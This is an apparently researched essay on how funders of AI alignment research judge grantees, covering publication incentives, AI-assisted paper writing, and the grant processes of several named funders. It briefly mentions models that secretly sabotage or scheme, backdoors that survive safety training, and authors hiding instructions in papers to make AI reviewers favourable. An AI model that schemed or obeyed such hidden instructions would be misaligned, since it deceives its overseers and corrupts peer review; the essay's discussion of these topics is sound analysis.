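How well this describes the real field depends on whether Wentworth's assumptions hold. There is good reason to think that people avoid risky work when others judge them by results. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) describes research by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, who concluded that scientists choose safe projects to make sure they have results to show the peers who will judge them. Dashun Wang and colleagues tracked 13,000 American faculty members and found that they published more and more in the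 years before tenure, when their jobs became permanent. Afterwards, those in fields such as mathematics and economics published less, which Wang attributes to branching out rather than working less.

People who work on hard problems don't always end up without results, though. Wentworth himself says that people with about the training of a postdoctoral physicist often see a way to approach these problems. Alice could also write up why she got stuck, which would save the next person several months. So whether she has "nothing to show" depends partly on whether her funder gives credit for such a report.

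Funders are also only partly responsible. Alice chooses to leave before anyone refuses to renew her grant. Wentworth adds that many people turn away from a hard problem within seconds if they see no way to start on it, and only later find reasons to think an easier one is worthwhile. If so, some researchers would drift towards easy problems even if their funders ignored output. Short grants probably make this drift worse. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, someone connected with MATS, the training programme, agreed that new researchers should not have to compete for grants so early, and wanted some of them to have a year or two to explore without a six-month deadline.

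The most disputed assumption is that easy work is less useful. Wentworth takes this as given and notes that his selection argument would work even if the easy problems were the right ones. One commenter thinks the easy problems mostly are the right ones, and that the field's worst mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. Another points out that theorists disagree about which problems are hard and important, so many of them must be wrong. That commenter guesses that researchers who persisted for years with a hopeless approach have done as much harm as those who looked for easy results. A funder who deliberately pays for work that has produced no results will support some researchers with hopeless approaches, and cannot reliably tell them from those about to succeed.

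### Do funders discourage ambition?

Dan Braun, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a 2026 LessWrong thread, *Dan Braun's Shortform*, that he wished the typical researcher in the field would choose more ambitious problems. He blamed job and funding incentives and thanked the people who had taken risks and not succeeded.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs. Many of them are at AI companies, which tend to assign people to work that matters to their current models. He disagreed about funding. He thought LessWrong readers were already too enthusiastic about ambitious new directions, and he could not think of one that deserved more encouragement. He also thought that the ambitious tone of early research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had made the research worse.

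A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said the philanthropy had made around $40 million in grants over the previous year for one kind of ambitious work, in which people worried about misalignment use mathematics to seek stronger guarantees of safety. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all causes in 2025. The grantmaker said Coefficient Giving wanted to fund more, and did not claim that the current amount was enough.

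The $40 million shows that a researcher with an ambitious mathematical agenda can get a grant, but not that the incentives are neutral, because researchers also compare a grant with their other options. Braun pointed out that a researcher who gets funding for unusual work might earn ten times as much at an AI company. The figure also leaves out researchers who never applied. Braun did not think grantmakers could easily fix the problem, since ambitious projects rarely have short-term milestones and the people proposing them often lack a conventional record.

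Shlegeris and Braun disagree partly about facts, such as how hard it is to get funding for ambitious work, but mostly about how valuable that work is, which no study of incentives can settle. If Shlegeris is right, a funder who pushed researchers to be more ambitious would get more bad research, just as one who pushed them to produce more might.

### The case for publishing more

The older evidence is mostly about researchers who publish too much, but many alignment researchers may publish too little. David Manheim, who helped distinguish the four variants of Goodhart's law, has argued on LessWrong that publication is a public good. The author does the work, and other people get most of the benefit, so researchers who ask only whether a paper is worth their own time will write too few. Manheim also thinks that people easily persuade themselves they are making progress when a reviewer would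 quickly tell them that someone has already done the work or that they haven't thought it through.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with the mainstream conferences. Other critics warned that a small, close-knit set of authors had written most of the papers on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. They feared that these authors might read too much into their results, as researchers who taught language to apes did some 50 years ago. Funders and researchers in the field often live in the same few cities and know each other socially, so a grantee's work may never reach a reader who has no stake in it.

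According to Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they don't publish at machine learning conferences. They usually said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that sort of paper, and were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, objects to the delay, since even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields.

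One researcher replied to Manheim that incentives already push people to put too much effort into visible signs of progress, because those signs, rather than progress itself, bring grants, jobs and status. The researcher added that preparing work for a conference might halve the time left for research or, worse, change what people choose to study. Manheim agreed that researchers care too much about visible signs, but still thought clearer writing was worth the effort. He suggested starting with preprints, which bring most of the benefits without the delay, though they bring less feedback. A new journal for alignment research may supply some of the missing feedback.

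These complaints are compatible, because a researcher can write a dozen forum posts a year, enough to impress a funder who counts posts, without explaining the work well enough for an outsider to find any mistakes. Turning the dozen posts into one clear preprint would lower the count and make the work easier to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports paying for output when people have written up almost none of their work.

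A funder can't do much about the research that AI companies keep to themselves. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's reviewers mostly worried about how a paper would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about the downsides. Anyone who judges the field by its published papers will therefore see too few discouraging results.

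### Papers are now cheap to write

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). To detect AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, identified the words it tended to use, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. They treated an author's first flagged abstract as the moment the author adopted AI, and compared these authors with similar ones who had no flagged abstracts.

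Authors who adopted AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43% and 89%, while those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. So many of the extra papers may report sound research by people who used to struggle with writing in English.

Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole increase. Someone who writes more papers is more likely to have an abstract flagged, so a productive spell could look like an effect of AI. The researchers also left out papers in the core AI subfields, to avoid confusing the effect of the tools with the boom in AI research, so their estimates don't cover much of alignment research. However, their data end in June 2024, and they expect better models to have much larger effects.

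Computer scientists seem to use AI more than most. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) examined 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and found the highest and fastest-growing use in computer science. Use was also higher in shorter papers, in crowded research areas, and among first authors who posted preprints often. We would expect this if people used AI to raise their paper count, but frequent authors may just have been quicker to try a new tool.

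Musser cites a January 2026 *Nature* study by James Evans and colleagues that covered 41 million papers and found an even larger difference. Scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who did not, and their careers advanced faster. They also tended to stay in established areas instead of exploring new ones. Productive, well-funded scientists may take up AI sooner, so the tools probably explain only part of the gap. But whatever the cause, a young researcher who sees colleagues doing this well has a strong reason to copy them.

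Faster writing makes skipping the checks more tempting. In the earlier example, a researcher with 2,000 hours could write an unchecked paper in 100 hours or a checked one in 200. If AI halves the writing time but not the checking time, the researcher can write 40 unchecked papers or about 13 checked ones. A funder who pays per paper would then pay the researcher three times as much for skipping the checks, up from twice as much. If AI halved the checking time too, the ratio would go back to two. The effect on a funder therefore depends on whether AI speeds up checking as much as writing.

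AI has also made good prose a poor guide to good research. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of the writing in preprints and recorded whether a journal or conference later published each one. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in the scores that reviewers gave to the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. Grantmakers who skim applications for signs of care and fluency may now favor the weaker ones.

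Volunteers have to read all this, and they wrote about 28,000 reviews for ICLR 2024, nearly four per paper. If submissions rose by 36%, as arXiv output did among authors who adopted AI, they would have to write about 10,000 more. Some reviewers have a chatbot do the review. ICML, another major conference, has condemned this in its publication ethics statement, according to Transformer, and has banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell an AI reviewer to be favourable. A funder may therefore be wrong to treat acceptance at a conference as proof that an expert read the paper carefully.

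Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, are less alarmed. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines and found that most trends continued largely unchanged after 2022. About 800 words, including "underscore", became markedly more common, but the density of scientific terms kept rising, which they take as evidence that AI has not diluted papers with vague filler. Computer science papers had been growing more similar in topic since well before chatbots, as the discipline focused increasingly on deep learning.

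Bekkerman and colleagues' results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in how papers are written. They are weaker evidence about whether the papers' findings are true, because the study mostly measured vocabulary, structure and topics. AI is good at producing a paper with the right terms under the right headings, so an unchecked AI-written paper would look normal in their data. The reviewers in Kusumegi and colleagues' study might still have marked it down.

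### Which findings carry over?

The findings about slicing and playing safe probably carry over, because they don't depend on a formula. The astronomers Heuritsch interviewed sliced papers and chose easy projects to win grants and telescope time, and alignment researchers who apply for a new grant every six months or every year are in much the same position. For them, slicing might mean getting a forum post, a preprint and a benchmark out of one result.

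Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning applies more strongly to conceptual alignment research than to most science, because funders can see so little of its quality. It applies less strongly to formal proofs, with experimental work somewhere in between. The usefulness of audits also depends on the kind of research. They could work for experiments much as Barnett and colleagues imagined, provided grantees share their code and data.

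The size of the effects in Australia and Norway does not carry over, because those governments paid by formula. The drift towards little-cited journals is also a poor guide, because an alignment researcher who wants a quick publication can post it online the same day. The comparable drift would be towards easy questions and benchmarks on which every new model scores higher. A funder could not detect this by looking at journals, as Butler did, and citations might hide it, since popular benchmarks are cited often.

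There is little reason to expect the findings on cash bonuses and misconduct to apply, because alignment funders don't usually pay authors a bonus for each paper. But if a new donor saved time by requiring applicants to have three papers, the requirement would create the kind of demand that paper mills serve, and applicants could now meet it with a chatbot instead.

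## How do funders of alignment research choose and monitor grantees now?

The main funders of alignment research don't appear to require a minimum number of papers, but they do look at past work, and their rules favour some ways of applying over others. We can see which by imagining an applicant who wants as many grants and papers as possible and doesn't care whether the research is good.

### The UK's Alignment Project

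The Alignment Project has published more detailed rules than most funders. Its first round opened in July 2025 and drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, or about one in 13 of those submitted.

All applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began with a short form. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed them up to 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and timing, and 200 for the budget. Reviewers asked whether the proposal was relevant, feasible and innovative, whether it would lead to clear and usable outputs, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Failing any one of these five criteria was enough for rejection, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification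 Questions* (2025).

Applicants also listed the five most relevant things that they and their collaborators had produced, such as papers, patents or software. Because the list was limited to five items, applicants would have gained nothing there by splitting a study into several papers. But the form also asked for a link to a profile on LinkedIn, Google Scholar or ORCID, a registry of researchers and their work. A Google Scholar profile shows every paper, total citations and the h-index, so a reviewer who followed the link would see the counts that the list leaves out. An applicant with a thin record could link to LinkedIn instead, and could add a well-known collaborator and list that person's work.

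Our imaginary applicant would do best to send in many proposals. The institute set no limit on distinct proposals, and a team didn't have to prove it could handle several projects unless several proposals succeeded. A chatbot can draft 1,200 words in minutes. If each proposal had the average one-in-eight chance of reaching the shortlist, and the chances were independent, ten proposals would give a 74% chance of getting at least one shortlisted. The chances are linked in practice, because a reviewer who doubts the team will doubt it every time, but extra proposals still help.

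Mass applications also make reviewing harder. Eight hundred forms of 1,200 words come to nearly a million words, and the institute planned to announce the shortlist about a week after the deadline, though it isn't clear whether it kept to that plan. At that speed, reviewers would have had little time to read anyone's five outputs, and a fluent form from a famous university probably had an advantage.

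The second stage was much harder to pass with a mass-produced proposal. Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert from the institute who questioned the method, the risks and the budget. An applicant who did not understand their own proposal would have struggled to hide that from a sponsor for so long. A panel then judged the full proposal. The institute kept sponsors off the panel so that they would not argue for teams they had helped. But because an expert had already improved each proposal, the panel learned less about how well the team could plan research alone.

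Applicants could win grants without a list of alignment papers. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received a grant to apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford received one to make the training of AI models more predictable. All four are eminent researchers, however, and the institute warned career changers that it was less likely to approve people who could not show they had delivered work in the field.

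The institute pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones. The team's employer therefore has to cover salaries first, which is easier for a university than for a new nonprofit. In exceptional cases, the institute may make one payment in advance. Most teams have a monthly call with their sponsor. At the end they submit a final report, and the institute's staff check whether the project has achieved the agreed outcomes. If a team can't finish and has no good reason, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back.

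A grantee who wanted an easy time would promise only what they were sure to deliver, such as a benchmark, some code and two nearly finished papers. A team investigating whether a particular safety guarantee is possible can't honestly promise that it is, but it could promise to report whatever it finds. The institute says it has no preference between theory and experiment, or between quick and slow benefits, but whether such a team feels free to propose this depends largely on its sponsor, who helps plan the milestones. The final check, as the institute describes it, is on delivery, so a team that hands in a mistaken result on time would presumably pass.

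The institute runs its smaller Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, in much the same way. Grantees also report against "financial and non-financial performance metrics", which the institute sets out in each grant agreement, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The institute does not list these metrics on its website, but if they include a number of papers, the fund gives grantees an incentive based on output.

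Around 700 applicants to the Alignment Project were turned down at the first stage without individual feedback. The institute told them they could revise their proposals for a later round, but the second round, announced for summer 2026, now looks unlikely to happen this year. With no feedback and no second chance, it made sense even for applicants who cared about quality to submit several proposals at the start.

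### Coefficient Giving seeks out proposals

In late 2024 an outsider used Coefficient Giving's public database to count $28 million in technical AI safety grants so far that year. 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarking, which measure what models can do and how they behave. Excluding those, technical safety grants had fallen by about 80% since 2022. These figures are rough, because the outsider sorted most grants by their titles alone. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the database lacked some grants, and the team's total for 2024 turned out to be about $40 million.

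The grantmaker also said that evaluations dominated because many of the grants came from a call for proposals that had asked for them. Evaluations don't directly make a model safer, but the grantmaker argued that they can persuade people to accept safeguards that take time and money. This may be right, but the year's focus on evaluations also suited anyone trying to publish a lot, since one benchmark can yield several papers.

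Coefficient Giving's next call, *TAIS RFP* (2025), asked for much more. It described 21 research areas, with a star for its favourites and a dagger for topics where it would set a high bar. For many areas it specified what would count as a convincing test. One starred area is control evaluations, which test whether people could keep using a model safely if it were secretly trying to sabotage them. A proposal had to include realistic tasks, a "blue team" to design the safeguards, and a "red team" to make the model attack them. In unlearning, where researchers try to make a model forget dangerous information, a method had to withstand an attacker with full access to the model's parameters, which existing methods had failed to do.

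These conditions make it harder to win a grant by passing an easy test, but they do less to prevent small variations on earlier work. Some of the example projects extend a published paper to a larger model or a new setting, and a researcher could do that again with each new release. One example, though, would test whether others can replicate a well-known finding that a standard form of safety training failed to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a model sees a certain trigger. Few funders invite that kind of checking. The stars also have a drawback, because a funder this large can start a fashion by naming its favourites.

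Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's technical team, wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that he spends most of his time getting better proposals, by writing calls, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards larger plans. Jason Gross once asked him for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million for a more ambitious project in formal verification, which uses proofs to show that software does what it should. They founded a company, Theorem, which was accepted by the start-up programme Y Combinator and valued highly by investors.

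Mendel tells this story to show how much a grantmaker can add, and Gross and Agrawal say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. But a high valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn, not how much safer it will make AI. The story also shows that applicants face different incentives in a conversation than on a form. A long publication list helps little when talking to someone who understands the subject. Confidence, ambition and an introduction from the right person probably help more, and an applicant could exaggerate those too.

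This approach also depends heavily on what the grantmakers know. Another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, who knew much less than Mendel about interpretability and theory, commented that without Mendel the philanthropy would have made fewer and less useful grants in those areas. A researcher who had held three calls with Coefficient Giving thought that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to recognise promising work on the hardest parts of alignment. When Mendel wrote, the technical team had three grant investigators and was on course to give out over $140 million in a year, or about $47 million each. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, says candidates would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year and could direct more than $100 million.

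Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, which funds policy work rather than technical research, recently paused its open call, partly to give staff more time to look for projects themselves. The pause removes the temptation to send in dozens of applications, but it also makes it harder for people whom no grantmaker knows to get funding.

### $160 million for Resolution

Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, announced a $160M grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, about a month after the nonprofit began, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution had no track record, so Coefficient Giving must have judged its people and its plan. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The Alignment Project had allowed about 16 weeks from opening applications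 to its last decisions, for grants of usually no more than £1 million.

Of the total, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. Neither condition is tied to papers, so Resolution gains nothing directly from splitting its results into more of them. But the conditions reward growth, and a careless organisation could meet the hiring condition by recruiting quickly. Neither side has published how many people Resolution must hire, how good they must be or who decides. A condition on inputs is still easier to defend than a condition on papers, because an organisation that can't find good researchers has no use for the extra money.

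Resolution says it aims to make faster progress towards more reliable alignment or find evidence of why alignment is hard. If Coefficient Giving takes the second aim seriously, a well-supported negative result would count as a success. The pressure to have something to show may instead come from future donors. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder to start with, and Resolution plans to raise larger sums from others after it has shown that its approach works, so it will need results that a new donor can appreciate.

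The grant also suggests that Coefficient Giving's priorities have changed a lot since 2024. It would have to spend at least $320 million on evaluations to give them two-thirds of its technical safety money in a year that included Resolution. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count for later years, so the present share is unknown.

### Many evaluators, and funders who choose among them

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a panel of evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, instead of a staff. The fund says that in 2025 twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous, advised one funder, Jaan Tallinn, in a main track and two others on fairness and freedom. According to the fund, each recommender estimates how valuable each extra dollar would be to an applicant. They discuss their estimates, vote on which topics to cover, and revise the estimates as they go. The funder then decides how far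 to follow each recommender.

In 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, adapted this system for many donors at once. Its head, Oliver Habryka (2026), set out the rules in *Lightcone Commons*. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them and says how much each project should get before the next becomes a better use of money. Funders can rank projects too, or rank evaluators and let them decide. When two funders support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $3 million wants a project to get up to $100,000, and a funder with $1 million wants it to get up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller funder pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

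Applying takes little effort. The application has four required sections in a free format, and applicants can revise their answers at any time. One application reaches every participating funder, and evaluators can recommend people who never applied, so applicants gain less from writing many applications. Habryka may also merge applications from the same organisation.

Weaker applicants have a different advantage here, because no funder or evaluator can veto another's grant and a project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator with money to allocate. Suppose ten evaluators judge independently, and each has a 10% chance of badly overrating a particular weak project. The chance that at least one does so is 65%. The same rule also protects unusual projects that nine evaluators dislike but one correctly values. Funders can limit the damage from overrating by giving less money to evaluators whose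 judgement they doubt.

Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money that funders direct through them, though very large funders pay a lower rate. An evaluator who spends 50 hours on a round and directs $2 million earns $40,000, or $800 an hour, while one who does the same work but directs $100,000 earns $40 an hour. The pay is meant to attract good people, and the platform's page *The commons without the tragedy* calls the rate better than almost anything else in the nonprofit world.

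But it also gives evaluators a reason to attract as much money as they can, because their income depends on how much funders trust them with, not on how the grants turn out. An evaluator who advises donors to wait for better projects earns nothing from the money those donors hold back. Habryka suggests that a funder who knows none of the evaluators should spend about ten hours reading their evaluations and watching their debates, so an evaluator benefits from writing many persuasive notes, whether or not the recommendations behind them are good.

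Some features have the opposite effect. Participating funders can read almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, and from the second round evaluators will be able to see past comments on returning applicants. Funders can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it more, the first $10,000 of the award refills that person's budget. This rewards people for spotting projects that others later support. But the later judges usually see the project only a few months on, so they may be agreeing with the first impression rather than checking the results.

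Habryka has also dropped some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's requirements, so evaluators no longer need to skim every application or attend meetings, and they can keep to subjects they know. That should make their opinions better informed, though an application outside everyone's speciality may get little attention. Habryka's team writes that very few signs of a good grant are reliable and even fewer are hard to game, which helps explain why it relies on named people rather than a scoring rule.

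### Many small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund also relied on its managers' judgement, but they made many more small decisions. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out 327 grants totalling $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each, according to a payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. It accepted 37% of applications, about five times the rate of the Alignment Project, and its median response time was 29 days.

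One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later 2.9. Each score was one person's overall opinion, with no separate scores for the quality of the idea or the applicant's past work.

The fund specialised in early-stage researchers outside universities, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*. Few of them had long publication lists for the fund to compare. Its part-time managers usually included people working in AI safety, who could read a forum post and judge the argument. An applicant looking for easy money would probably have written posts to please those managers and applied again whenever a grant ended. Applying repeatedly was easy because the fund responded quickly and applicants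 had a one-in-three chance of a grant.

As the fund closes, much of this work is moving to other organizations, including Lightcone Commons. The fund and its sister, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, each contributed about $2 million to Lightcone Commons' first round. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, its grantmakers consider the applicant's track record and look for a clear account of how a project would reduce the risk from AI. They will still fund a project with a vaguer case if they think it is good enough.

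### The dispute over written criteria

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had closed for lack of money, accused the five largest AI safety funders of judging governance grants informally. Funders had rejected the group in short emails without scores. The critic had once helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where every applicant knew the scoring in advance. A programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had pledged, for example, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The critic wanted AI safety funders to publish similar points and weights, based partly on countable results such as meetings, papers or laws per dollar. Under this proposal, grantmakers could still overrule the total if they wrote down why.

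The critic sent a draft to all five funders. Several corrected factual errors, and some of their grantmakers defended the informal approach:

- One Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any functioning fund had formal criteria, and added that the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles.
- Another had once hoped to estimate how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think that such estimates were too difficult to get right.
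- A third grantmaker feared that if funders counted meetings with Congress, advocacy groups would book hundreds of useless ones.

The critic responded to the last point by suggesting that funders also score the quality of meetings. Restaurants know what a food inspector will look for, and they clean their kitchens because there is no easier way to look clean.

Coefficient Giving had published six considerations for governance grants, including the applicant's track record, judgement and cost-effectiveness, so the claim that there were no criteria goes too far. The critic acknowledged these considerations. However, Coefficient Giving had not published how much each one mattered or what would earn a high mark. The complaint also applies less to technical research, since the 2025 call set out detailed requirements for individual research areas.

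Counting papers or meetings per dollar would bring back the problem that Australia had. The comparison with restaurants is weak for conceptual arguments about future AI systems, because nobody can inspect them the way an inspector can see a kitchen. Adding more factors may only add more things to game. The more modest part of the proposal is stronger, which is that a grantmaker can score a project on each criterion without counting anything, and can record the reasons for ignoring the total. If the records showed that grantmakers kept overruling the scores in favour of people they knew, the funder could act. The critic estimated that designing and explaining such a system would cost around $600,000 a year for a funder giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance.

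Written criteria alone would not give applicants the explanations the critic wanted. The Alignment Project had five criteria and still rejected hundreds of applicants without telling them individually which ones they had failed.

### What outsiders can't see

Members of the Alignment Project's coalition may each score proposals by their own criteria, which the institute's guidance does not include. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators decide who may read their evaluations, usually the other evaluators and the funders, so a rejected applicant may never learn what they wrote. There are good reasons for some privacy. When the Long-Term Future Fund reported on 2022 and early 2023, 52 grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, had asked it not to publish reports on their grants. Evaluators may also be less frank about a colleague's work if the colleague will read what they write.

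The most useful missing information is about the applicants who were turned down. Lists of successful applicants can't show whether long publication records win grants, because rejected applicants may have had records just as long. The UK AI Security Institute could check this without naming anyone, since it holds more than 800 application forms, most of which presumably link to a profile. It could compare how many papers the 101 shortlisted applicants had published with how many the others had. A large gap would not prove that reviewers were counting papers, since better researchers may also publish more. To test whether publication records influenced reviewers, the institute could give some reviewers the same forms without the profile links and see whether they chose different people.

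## How should a funder judge a researcher's past work?

An applicant's past work is some of the best evidence of whether they can do what they propose, so even a funder who never counts papers needs a way to judge it. Past work may already influence funding panels more than the proposal does. In a trial listed by the Innovation Growth Lab, researchers gave half the panelists each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half the CV and a one-paragraph summary. The researchers detected no difference in how the two halves ranked the applicants. The panelists may have relied mainly on the CVs, but a good summary may also contain most of what a panel needs.

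### Limits on what applicants can list

The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's largest research funder, used to let applicants list as many publications as they wished. In 2010 it limited the CV to five. The DFG's *Grant Proposals and Final Reports May Cite up to Ten Publications* (2014) explains that the funder wanted to discourage people from judging researchers by numbers drawn from publication lists, a practice it thought put researchers under great pressure and had led to falsified lists. Some review boards objected that five was too few in their fields, so in 2014 the DFG raised the limit to ten. Applicants can now list ten peer-reviewed publications and ten other products, such as preprints, software or blog posts.

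The US National Science Foundation also allows ten products, of which up to five should be closely related to the project, according to Cal Poly's *NSF CV Format* (2025). The UK limits the number of outputs per university department rather than per individual. Its national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), helps distribute about £2 billion a year, according to the news site edCentral. Under the rules in REF 2029 (2025), a department with the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers will submit 50 outputs from an eight-year period. It no longer has to include work by every researcher, but it should explain why if more than five outputs depend on one person. If two outputs share a lot of material, the assessors will count that material only once, which removes much of the reward for splitting one study into several papers.

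Limiting researchers to a list of five papers reduces the advantage of volume but doesn't remove it. If one paper in ten is excellent, someone with 50 papers can fill the list with excellent ones, while someone with 20 has only two. But once the list is full, another ordinary paper adds nothing. Asking for the most relevant work instead of the best reduces the advantage further. Reviewers also have to value careful negative results, because Higginson and Munafò's model suggests that judging people on a few papers can make research worse if novelty counts most.

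Some evidence suggests that reviewers have changed their habits. DFG's *Introduction of a Standardised CV Template* (2024) compares two surveys of reviewers in a large German funding programme. The share who looked up applicants' full publication lists fell from 62% in 2018 to 46% in 2023, and the share who looked up performance indicators fell from 55% to 40%. However, the 2018 reviewers were judging full proposals and the 2023 reviewers were judging drafts, which may deserve less research. The DFG had also limited publication lists since 2010, so the limit alone can't explain a change after 2018. The surveys covered only reviewers, so they don't show whether researchers now publish fewer or better papers.

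### What the signatories have done

Many funders have promised to rely less on numbers. Signatories of the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) agree not to judge researchers by the impact factors of the journals they publish in, which measure how often an average article in each journal is cited. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which began in 2022, go further by promising to base assessment mainly on expert judgement, recognise many kinds of contribution, and stop using journal-based measures and the h-index inappropriately.

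DFG's *CoARA Action Plan 2024* (2024) describes how one CoARA member tells reviewers not to consider impact factors or h-indices, and plans to train the chairs of its review meetings to question any mention of numbers. If a reviewer says that a paper appeared in *Science* and has many citations, the chair should ask what the paper contributed. The reviewer might answer that it led to a method that other researchers now use. If the reviewer has no answer, the panel learns that the reviewer was relying only on the journal and the citation count. An alignment funder could adopt this habit at almost no cost.

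The DFG describes joining the Coalition as a continuation of what it was already doing, so its reforms are not good evidence that signing changes how a funder behaves. No one has shown that members now choose better researchers, either. The best-studied reform is the narrative CV, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose.

### What happens when applicants write prose?

In the British version of the narrative CV, applicants describe their contributions to research, to other people's development, to the research community and to society. An alignment researcher could include investigating an incident or maintaining code that other teams rely on.

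Ioppolo, Hampton and colleagues tested narrative CVs in five real recruitments of postdoctoral researchers at the University of Cambridge (*Exploring the use of Résumé for Research and Innovation Narrative CVs*). They asked candidates for both a standard and a narrative CV. Panel members ranked the candidates after seeing one of the two, chosen at random for each candidate, and again after seeing both. A third of the candidates interviewed felt they could show a wider range of achievements with the narrative CV, but the most common complaint was that it was hard to find something to say in every section. Nine of the 12 panel members interviewed said that relying on the narrative CV alone would have made little or no difference to how they ranked the strongest candidates. Another would have shortlisted someone who, judging by the standard CV, had exaggerated in the narrative one.

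After the trial had grown to 13 recruitments, *The effects of Narrative CVs in postdoctoral recruitment* (Ciampi, Ioppolo and colleagues) reported that panels generally ranked people higher on narrative CVs than on standard ones, but ranked women lower. These results are preliminary. After 16 recruitments, *Rethinking Academic Recruitment* (Ciampi, 2025) still reported that panel members saw little effect on shortlisting. The format also seemed to favour applicants from British or European backgrounds.

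Grant panels may behave differently, since they judge a project as well as a person. For *Narrative CVs* (2024), Varga and Kaltenbrunner sat in on panels in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Some reviewers came to value a wider range of achievements, such as teamwork in a laboratory. But one Dutch reviewer praised applicants for publishing in prestigious journals, although the funder had told reviewers not to name journals. When an official objected, the reviewer kept searching for the publication. *SciCV, the Swiss National Science Foundation's new CV format* similarly found that reviewers considered more information but still judged people mainly by publications.

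Reviewers also disliked boasting, such as one applicant's claim to have invented a new field. In a 2023 survey by the Luxembourg National Research Fund (FNR), about 70% of reviewers said they had used online sources to verify narrative CVs, mostly to check publications, education and career history. Three-quarters of applicants said a narrative CV took longer to write than a traditional one.

AI may weaken the narrative CV further. *FundingClaw* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes whole grant proposals. CoARA's *Narrative CV* page lists the effect of language models among possible topics for further research. A reviewer can therefore learn little about a researcher from a polished account of their career, but can use it to decide which work to read and what to check.

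### Can experts recognise good research?

Reading the work helps only if experts can tell good research from bad. Two economists tested this on 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared each proposal's panel score with the papers and citations the grant later produced. A score one standard deviation worse, a typical difference between grants, was associated with about 15% fewer citations.

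The 15% gap is adjusted for the applicant's publication record, earlier grants, career stage and institution. Without adjusting for the publication record and other details about the applicant, the gap was about 20%. So the panels had noticed something they could not have learned from a list of publications. But their scores were a weak guide to any single grant. The average grant received 291 citations, so a 15% gap is about 44 citations, while the standard deviation was 574. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality.

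In one experiment, experienced NIH reviewers evaluated real proposals that the agency had funded, some on the first try and others only after revision. The reviewers could not reliably tell the two groups apart. Earlier work by the same team found that discussion widened the differences between panels. But every proposal in the experiment had won a grant, so the result doesn't show that reviewers would miss a bad one.

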